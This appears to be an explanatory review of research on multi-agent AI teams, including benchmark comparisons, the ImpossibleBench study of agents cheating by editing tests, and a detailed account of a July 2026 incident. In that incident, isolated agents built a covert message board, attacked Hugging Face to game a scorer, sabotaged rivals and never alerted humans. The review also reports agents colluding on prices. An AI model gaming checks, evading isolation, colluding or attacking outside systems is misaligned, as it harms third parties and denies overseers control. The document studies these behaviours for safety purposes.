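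Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. A centralised team had an orchestrator that assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents debated until they agreed. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let the sub-agents talk to one another. The single agent and the teams all had the same prompts, tools and overall budget, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than the single agent.

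The table shows average success rates for the lone agent and the centralised team, starting with the benchmark on which the lone agent did worst.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
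| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |
| Workbench | office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |

The gain on financial analysis was 28 percentage points, or 80.8% of the lone agent's score. The largest loss was on PlanCraft, where independent teams succeeded 17.0% of the time, 70.0% less often than the lone agent. Averaged over all benchmarks and kinds of team, teamwork lowered the score by 0.3%.

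Individual runs help explain the contrast. A lone agent investigating a merger searched the news, then company filings, and ran out of turns before it had covered enough of the subject. A centralised team assigned the news, the filings and the effects on operations to three agents and combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a lone agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. The centralised team divided the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the lookup is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages used up budget that the agents needed for planning.

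Financial analysis and Minecraft planning score almost the same on Kim and colleagues' scale of task complexity, 0.41 and 0.42 out of 1. But an analyst can study revenue and costs separately, while most steps in Minecraft crafting depend on the one before.

Some teams also made fewer of certain kinds of mistakes. Lone agents failed to use information they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Independent teams had nobody to check their work and did no better than lone agents in this respect. Hybrid teams had the most elaborate communication, and in 12% of cases they misread one another's messages, clashed over who should do what or lost track of the shared state.

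The token budgets may not have matched exactly. Over all six benchmarks, the lone agent and the centralised team succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), but Kim and colleagues report three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for the lone agent. If both had used the same number of tokens, their successes per 1,000 tokens would be about equal. Some of the team's gain on financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation.

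### A threshold near 45%

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation that estimates the success rate from properties of the model, the task and the team. Two of its terms give a threshold for when to use a team. If P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average, then adding agents changes the estimated success rate in proportion to

0.040 − 0.236P.

This is zero when P = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. A team should help if the lone agent succeeds less often than that and hurt performance if the lone agent succeeds more often.

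The 45% threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing could lie well above or below 45%. The average lone agent scored about 46%, so a point 0.17 standard deviations above the average should be somewhat higher than 45%. The second number is also no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues allow for the resemblance between results on the same benchmark. Teams still tend to do well on the tasks that lone agents do well, and that result remains significant, but it is a different claim from the existence of a threshold.

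Kim and colleagues checked the threshold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether a team would beat the lone agent for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each score came from only 20 tasks and had a margin of error of about 20 points. Yang and Shi point out that the check also compared the lone agent with the best of the four teams each time, which gave teams four chances to win by luck.

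There is still a good reason to expect the value of a team to shrink as the single agent improves. Suppose a team rescues a fraction f of the tasks a lone agent would fail and spoils a fraction b of those it would complete. If the lone agent succeeds with probability p, the team's gain is

f(1 − p) − bp,

which is zero at p = f/(f + b). As p rises, there are fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil.

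In this simple model, the threshold depends on the task. If a team solves half of the tasks a lone agent fails and fails a tenth of those it solves, the team is worth using until the lone agent succeeds 83% of the time. If those two fractions are swapped, the threshold is 17%. Financial analysis probably resembles the first case and Minecraft planning the second. A threshold that varies by task would also explain why a centralised team lost on Terminal-Bench, even though the lone agent succeeded only 34% of the time. A single figure such as 45% is at best an average over the tasks Kim and colleagues happened to choose.

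### Teams that serve customers

In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on τ²-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent has to follow a written policy and leave the company's database, or the customer's phone, in the right state. Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a centralised team built from the same model. In the team, only the orchestrator talked to the customer, only a database agent could use the tools, and a third agent advised on the policy.

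Each system attempted 50 tasks three times for each combination of model and company. The team could use up to four times as many tokens as the lone agent needed in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile). This is more generous than an equal budget, so the agents have room to talk to one another.

Thirteen combinations passed the basic checks that the team was working properly. With the same simulated customer throughout, the team did worse than the lone agent in 12 and tied in one. In the main analysis, which covered 12 of the 13, the team scored an average of 28 points lower. Four combinations show the range of differences.

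| Model and company | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, phone company | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, phone company | 34.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, phone company | 91.3% | 10.7% |

The lone agent was clearly below 45% only in the first two combinations, so the rule predicts a gain only in those two, but the team lost in both.

Conversations in which the team ran out of budget account for about three quarters of the average loss. Removing the budget limit brought the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite team level with the lone agent, but it then used 5.5 times as many tokens. The GPT-5 nano team at the phone company still lost by 10 points. The team also did not make detectably fewer wrongful changes to the database, and preventing those changes was the main reason for having a policy advisor.

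The only gain from using a team came when Yang and Shi changed the model playing the customer from GPT-5.2 to GPT-4.1, the benchmark's default. On the airline tasks, where GPT-5 nano had previously done equally well alone and as a team, it now scored 37.3% alone and 47.3% as a team. Most of the change came from the lone agent doing worse. A gain at 37.3% fits the 45% rule, but it is one result among many comparisons, and the change in results between the two customers was small enough to be chance. Still, it shows that the choice of simulated customer can affect whether a team appears to help.

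Yang and Shi also acknowledge a serious flaw in their team. The orchestrator never saw the definitions of the tools it was telling the database agent to use. About 13% of its orders to change the database named a tool that did not exist, and the database agent carried out only 25% of the orders exactly as written, far below the 90% they had required in their published plan. When they showed the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders exactly as written, but they did not repeat the full experiment.

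To narrow down the cause, Yang and Shi tested a single agent that planned and reviewed each step as the team did, but in one context and with the same token limit. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the phone company tasks, this agent scored 36.0%, compared with 34.0% for the ordinary lone agent and 12.0% for the team. The extra planning therefore did not lower the score. The team did worse either because it divided the work or because its orchestrator, unlike the single agent, could not see the tool definitions.

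Yang and Shi could not establish whether teams lose more as models improve. If they had plotted the team's gain against the lone agent's score, luck would have created a downward slope even if ability made no difference, because a lucky score for the lone agent raises the baseline and lowers the gain. They therefore measured each model's ability by its scores with the other two companies, but the estimated slope was too uncertain to distinguish a steep decline from none. The same effect of luck could have made the 45% rule look better in Kim and colleagues' check, where each score came from 20 tasks.

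The phone-company tasks need two parties in the sense that only the customer can operate the phone. But the customer is already part of the task, and a second agent on the company's side cannot supply what the first one lacks. The orchestrator also has to pass on anything new the customer mentions.

### Half a map each

None of these benchmarks required an agent to have a partner. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) created that need by splitting information between two agents. Each agent received a copy of the same 6-by-6 maze with about half of the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents could write to each other however they liked, but had to agree on every move.

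The score is the fraction of the route that the agents completed. If the shortest route has eight steps and they stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75. Davidson and colleagues tested each of 32 models alone with the full map, alone with both half-maps, and paired with a copy of itself.

About half of the models scored almost perfectly with the full map. Around a third did clearly worse when they had to combine two half-maps on their own, and nearly all did clearly worse in pairs. A pair has the same information as one agent with both half-maps, so the second drop comes from having to work with another agent. This drop was especially large for small distilled models, which are trained to imitate a bigger one.

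Many failures began when the agents did not establish what their words meant. In one game played by two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second read them as (column, row). The confusion was not immediately obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order.

OpenAI's o3 avoided this by opening with a full description of its coordinate system, its starting position and the squares it needed to know about. GPT-4.1 mini explained only the symbols on its map. Together, the two models scored 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's looser style when the partner started the conversation.

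Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the first message before a weaker model replaced it. This greatly improved the result, although o3 had seen only half of the map and could not have worked out the route. The longer the weak models had talked before o3 joined, the less o3 helped. Much of the gap thus comes from how an agent opens the conversation, which training or a written instruction could plausibly teach.

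These pairs depended on each other only because Davidson and colleagues withheld half of the map from each. Outside the laboratory, agents that belong to different companies, or have different access rights, often face the same restriction.

### Shared searches and shared code

Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 used newer models and much larger groups. In one, 45 coordinating agents searched fifteen projects for security flaws. They all received the same instructions, and each had its own virtual machine. They used a shared forum to coordinate and to review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents searched independently, each in a part of the code that Anthropic had assigned to it.

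| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens used | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |
| Coordinating agents | 266 | 27 million | about 100,000 |

The coordinating agents' apparent threefold advantage in efficiency may partly reflect where they searched. Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to the core directories of each project, and about half of the 266 flaws were elsewhere, perhaps where flaws were easier to find. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw if only the core directories count. By rough arithmetic, the coordinating agents then used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, still fewer than the independent agents, even with the tokens they spent outside those directories included. A fair test would give both groups the same budget and the same freedom to choose where to search.

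The two methods found only 12 flaws in common. The coordinating agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and moved to wherever the search was going well. These are advantages of working together, but no agent in this search depended on another, because the others could carry on if one missed a flaw.

Agents depend on one another much more when they build one program. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game. Each agent proposed changes to the shared code, and the group had to merge them. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their changes, and this share fell most steeply for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but dealt with only a few. The agents abandoned many changes that conflicted with one another.

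Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a large share while often working on files that other agents had written. Every model's games were poor. Telling the agents which roles to fill, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. Anthropic did not report what one agent would have produced in the same time, so the experiment compares how models coordinate but doesn't show whether a group does better than a single agent.

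Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices, which reduces the value of having many of them. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems, although they could have told one another what they were doing.

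In a different experiment, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Although the agents worked in the same place, their instructions conflicted, and all the models Anthropic tested began by sabotaging their rivals, for example by disabling accounts or repeatedly stopping the others' processes. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed on a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

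### Facts that only one member knows

Anthropic's split-information experiment comes closest to a task that no single agent can solve. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts. No agent could reliably find the right answer from the facts it had, but the private facts put together showed that the other option was better.

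With most models, a majority of the agents chose the better option in only 17% to 36% of 400 trials. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. The groups did worse than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time, because they kept returning to the facts that everyone shared. Agents either did not mention what only they knew or did not insist on it once the others seemed to agree. Psychologists have found the same pattern in human groups.

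Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, which was still less often than one agent with all the facts. A stronger model can therefore overcome most of this failure without any change to the task. Even so, Anthropic argues that coordination also needs social pressure.

The agents seem able to make agreements. When Anthropic had three to eight of them compete as sellers and gave them a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Each seller could easily see what it would gain from an agreement. In the hiring task, however, an agent has to recognise that a fact it holds is important and unknown to the others, and the discussion contains no sign of either.

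Becoming more receptive to lone dissenters would help agents here but could do harm elsewhere, so they need to learn when to believe one. Anthropic also tested whether an agent could notice that one of its four sources was lying, and in that test the better response was to trust that source less.

### Where a team repays its cost

A team has the clearest advantage when the work divides into mostly independent parts and one agent cannot cover them all within its budget. Financial analysis and the web searches on which Moonshot reported gains for Kimi K2.5 fit this description. The search for flaws probably does too, although Anthropic's comparison does not measure the advantage fairly. A team is also useful when agents hold different information and none is allowed to see all of it, provided they share what matters.

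A team mostly adds overhead on tasks whose steps depend on one another or that one agent already does well. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, measured this overhead in tokens for teams of 1 to 32 agents that wrote web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight, which they treat as the efficient size. But the total kept rising as the team grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens overall. That part of their study did not measure quality, so it cannot show whether the larger teams wrote better software.

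A team can lose to a single agent in these tests because the task has little work to divide or because the team works together badly. PlanCraft had almost nothing to divide, so better teamwork could at most reduce the team's disadvantage, and an orchestrator rewarded for results would learn to do the work itself. In the maze and hiring tasks, a single agent with all the information did far better than the group. Training could improve the group's results a lot there, because its members already have the information they need between them and fail only to combine it.

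The hiring task should not stall learning either. If a group succeeds 17% of the time, about 95% of batches of 16 attempts would contain at least one success, and almost none would contain only successes. Agents would therefore have examples to learn from immediately, unlike the foraging agents, which had to discover a joint action by chance.

However, if the shared facts always favour the wrong option, agents might learn to earn the reward by voting against the option those facts favour, without exchanging any private information. To prevent this, a designer would have to include cases in which the shared facts favour the right option, and others in which the lone dissenter is mistaken, so that only agents that compare what they know score well on all of them.

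## Impossible tasks and cheating, alone and in groups

In the hiring task, agents might learn a shortcut, but they could also earn the reward honestly by sharing what they know. An impossible task can't be passed honestly, so researchers can use such tasks to measure how readily agents cheat. A developer who trains agents on impossible tasks by mistake may reward cheating.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

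In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made 452 programming tasks impossible. Each task has written instructions and a set of tests, which are short programs that run the agent's code and compare its output with an expected answer. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, changed the tests to contradict the instructions. In one version of each task, it changed a single expected answer, for example from 2, which the instructions imply, to 3. In the other version, it kept the original test and added another with a different expected answer, so the tests also contradict each other.

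The agents could read and edit the tests, and after each failed submission they saw which tests had failed. Their instructions were to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore counts as cheating. The tasks were 349 from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to repair real software, and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. Zhong and colleagues discarded any SWE-bench task whose tests the known correct repair could still pass, but they couldn't check the LiveCodeBench problems this way because those had no standard solutions.

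GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of those with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of those with one changed answer.

More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, so a developer can apparently make a model more capable without making it cheat more. All eight models that Zhong and colleagues tested date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the exact cheating rates are a poor guide to current models.

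Agents cheated more often on the impossible version of a task if the original was easy than if it was hard. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs time to understand a complicated program, even just to cheat. An impossible task may therefore lead to more cheating when the cheat is easy to find.

### Instructions and a way to stop

Small changes to the set-up had large effects on some models. The table shows cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests.

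| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A permitted way to stop | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A permitted way to stop | Software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

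The looser instructions told agents to implement what the description asked for and not to change the tests. The stricter ones also told them to look for flawed tests, to stop if they found one, and not to shape their code to pass it. For the short problems, the stricter instructions did not measurably change scores on the original, solvable tasks.

Strict instructions helped much less on the software repairs, possibly because agents could not really stop. The program required a fixed number of turns, so an agent that explained the problem received another report of failed tests. Zhong and colleagues then let agents submit a set phrase to request a human and end the run. With this option, GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less, and their scores on solvable tasks fell by a fairly small amount, but Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

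Giving agents several tries raised the pass rate on solvable repairs from 80% to 83% on average, and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. With read-only tests, agents solved the original tasks about as well as before. They could no longer edit the tests, which was how Claude models mostly cheated, but they could still write code that passed without following the instructions.

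### What a rewarded cheat teaches

*ImpossibleBench* measures how trained models behave, but during training a successful cheat also changes the model. If every attempt at an impossible task is honest and fails, learning stalls. Under GRPO, however, a single successful cheat gets the same large advantage as a rare honest success would. Training then makes the cheat more likely and the honest attempts less likely.

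A model that learns to cheat on one task may also cheat on others. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2024 study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models in simple environments that were easy to game. The models then gamed more complex environments and sometimes altered their own reward function.

OpenAI found signs of something similar when it reviewed its training runs from May and June 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) summarises the review, and a technical report published the same day gives more detail. In one run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not open, though OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept trying and attempted to get around the block on internet access. Four days later, in another run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in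 a shared system asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the system gradually became a message board.

Some of this behaviour earned reward. For example, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program was rewarded after it gained access to the original and copied it. During one of the runs that produced the model chiefly responsible for the July incident, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of the computer system. Their unauthorised communication did not increase overall, but serious cases, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply.

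OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of permitted teamwork. It trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and some agents apparently learned to look for partners even when the tool was switched off. If so, training taught them to cooperate more generally than OpenAI intended.

The evidence for this comes from OpenAI's own review after the incident, which used monitoring methods improved in hindsight. OpenAI does not report a comparison run without the impossible tasks or the collaboration training, so the review does not show how much either contributed. Agents may also have probed more just because they were becoming more capable.

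### The July 2026 incident

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular security flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

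Many of the tasks were impossible, because a real flaw does not always give an attacker a way in. ExploitGym's developers did not intend this, but they estimate that it affects about 30–40% of the target programs. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22%. This figure may be lower because OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, so an agent could have passed an impossible task in some other way.

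About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got in by exploiting security flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Most were trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could pass tasks they could not solve.

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. Relative to their number, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the other 700. Agents normally stop once they solve their task, so those still running were mostly stuck. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the discussion.

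METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents cooperated. Two staff members from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

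They could not read that much text, so they left much of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. METR caught several errors in this analysis and warns that the agents may have coordinated less well than it suggests. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says no redaction affected its conclusions.

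### How the agents divided the work

The main message board began on the evening of 8 July. An agent had concluded that its task was impossible, because the program discarded the result of the flaw the agent was supposed to use. The agent left a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task but a much larger budget arrived. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects so it could take over the research. The second agent then acted as an orchestrator, although nobody had given it that role. It split the group's main problem, how to get a passing score, into several lines of work and assigned them to other agents.

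While active, the newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Many agents passed parts of their work on to others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that METR traced back to this orchestrator. Other coordinators took over much of this role during the attack on Hugging Face, so losing one agent did not stop the group. However, activity fell sharply after many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time on 12 July.

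Agents also shared information freely. Just over half of the messages that METR could classify offered information or ideas, and about a quarter asked for something. By contrast, groups in Anthropic's hiring task failed because their members did not mention or insist on what only they knew. Besides using different models, the two cases posed different problems. On the message board, most agents were looking for the same thing, so an agent could easily tell when it had found something others needed.

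The group developed its own rules. Agents could veto a plan, claim ownership of a shared file, or ask others to hold off. When one owner stopped responding, a teammate announced a deadline, waited for objections and then replaced the missing file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate. But the rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead when nobody answered. Others overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to pause.

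Useful habits can spread through a group of agents by imitation, without any change to the agents' parameters. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main list had become too long, and other agents copied it.

### Agents that risked their own result

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make its task impossible to finish. The orchestrator assigned certain agents to recruit volunteers for these experiments, especially volunteers with little budget left. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while giving the group information that a lone agent could not have obtained.

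Many of the agents believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen the answer to their task by illegitimate means and expected the scorer to disqualify them. One such agent still had a large budget when others urged it to end its run for the group. It wrote that its own prospects might already be near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." In the stag hunt, this agent's payoff for working alone would be close to zero, so it gave up almost nothing by helping.

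An agent that still hoped to pass was more cautious. It had been the first to propose one kind of experiment, but it cancelled its attempt minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too high. Another volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. A recruiter told it that the result would save hundreds of other agents and asked it to keep its promise. The volunteer wrote that it would go ahead, though METR did not confirm that it had.

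METR noticed no free riding, such as agents trying to get others to do their tasks. This may be partly because an agent with an impossible task had no better use for its remaining budget. The agents also had a common interest, since a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of them. Only 21 wrote about helping other agents or the group. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

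The agents did not need one another to cheat. Within hours of the first message, they could work out the expected answer to any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days working together to pass a check that the scorer did not make. An agent's incentive to cooperate depends on how it expects to be scored, which may differ from how the designer scores it.

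### Permission from other agents

Agents often wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, but this seldom stopped them. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined the attack. One agent wrote that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, so it should continue.

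OpenAI quotes several agents that decided the activity was wrong and refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access, but dropped the plan when a second agent objected that this would be manipulation. But METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it.

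Agents also treated one another's messages as permission. One stopped because its user had authorised an attack only on the original target, not on Hugging Face. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline, and it continued. Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation as transferring authority along with the work, but the second agent had no authority to transfer.

### An existing tendency or a learned one

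OpenAI calls the July runs evaluations, which normally measure a model without changing its parameters. If that was true here, the agents already tended to cooperate, and any reward for cooperating would have come in earlier training rather than during the incident. The research model had trained while the earlier message board existed, and OpenAI's models had also learned to work together through the company's collaboration tool.

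The incident shows that impossible tasks can lead agents with this tendency to cooperate on a large scale, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how much the impossible tasks mattered. These agents also had very large budgets, fewer safeguards than released models, and a shared system for communicating. A controlled experiment would give similar agents the same communication channel but no access to outside systems, and vary only whether their tasks could be solved.

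### Screening out impossible tasks

Developers could remove impossible tasks before training. For programming tasks, they can check that a known correct solution passes the tests. But many tasks have no known solution, and OpenAI says that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

Discarding every task that agents repeatedly fail is a poor way to remove impossible tasks, especially when the aim is to teach cooperation. For example, if two agents succeed at a joint task only once in 400 attempts on average, they have a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row. A designer who discarded tasks after 128 failures would therefore lose nearly three quarters of such tasks. A better method is to write a joint solution when creating each task and check that a group following it can pass.

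Developers may still want some deliberately impossible tasks to test for cheating. No honest attempt can pass such a task, so developers can recognise a cheat without judging the agent's motives. Language models were much less reliable at spotting cheats in tests by Zhong and colleagues, catching 86–89% of them on short problems but only 42–65% on software repairs.

### Rewarding an honest report

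Another remedy is to reward an agent for reporting that it cannot do a task. OpenAI is expanding its use of scoring that rewards models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It has not yet published results on how well this works.

The size of the reward for reporting failure affects whether agents try a task first. Suppose 22% of tasks are impossible, an honest attempt at any other task succeeds 10% of the time, and success earns a reward of 1. A first attempt then earns 0.078 on average. If every report of failure earned 0.2, agents would do better to report failure without trying. If only reports on impossible tasks earned 0.2, reporting without trying would earn 0.044 on average, so agents would do better to try first.

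After 20 failures, the probability that the task is impossible rises to about 70%. Reporting that the task is impossible now earns 0.14 on average and another attempt only 0.03, so the agent does better to report. But a cheat that works one time in five would earn 0.2 on average. To make reporting the better choice, the designer would have to penalise cheating or raise the reward for a correct report. If that reward went above about 0.35, however, agents would again do better to report before trying.

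Rewarding only correct reports requires knowing which tasks are impossible. Designers know this for tasks they have deliberately made impossible, as Zhong and colleagues did. Mixing some of these tasks into training could teach agents to report failure honestly, and the agents might then do so on tasks that are impossible by accident.

If a designer rewards an agent for truthfully reporting that it cannot do a task alone, the agent can earn a reward without cooperating, as it can when it is able to cheat by itself. The designer could instead reward reports of failure only when no group could have done the task. An agent that only needs a partner would then have to find one to earn a reward.

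### An approved way to ask for help

The first message on the July board was a request for help from an agent that was supposed to work alone. An official channel would let such an agent ask a person whether the task is broken, or ask another agent to take on part of it. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 and o3 cheated much less when they could call for a human, which suggests that such a channel could prevent some cheating. Claude Opus 4.1's behavior changed much less, which suggests that some models would also need training to use the channel.

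Clear limits may help as well. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often agents broke into computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. It reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. It also reports a similar result with its programming tool Codex, but calls that result preliminary. The tests changed both the instructions and the software, so they do not show which helped.

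OpenAI is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Agents that learned to distrust every message from another agent would lose the benefits of legitimate teamwork. Training would therefore need to include both agents with real authority to assign work and agents that falsely claim it, and reward a model for telling them apart.
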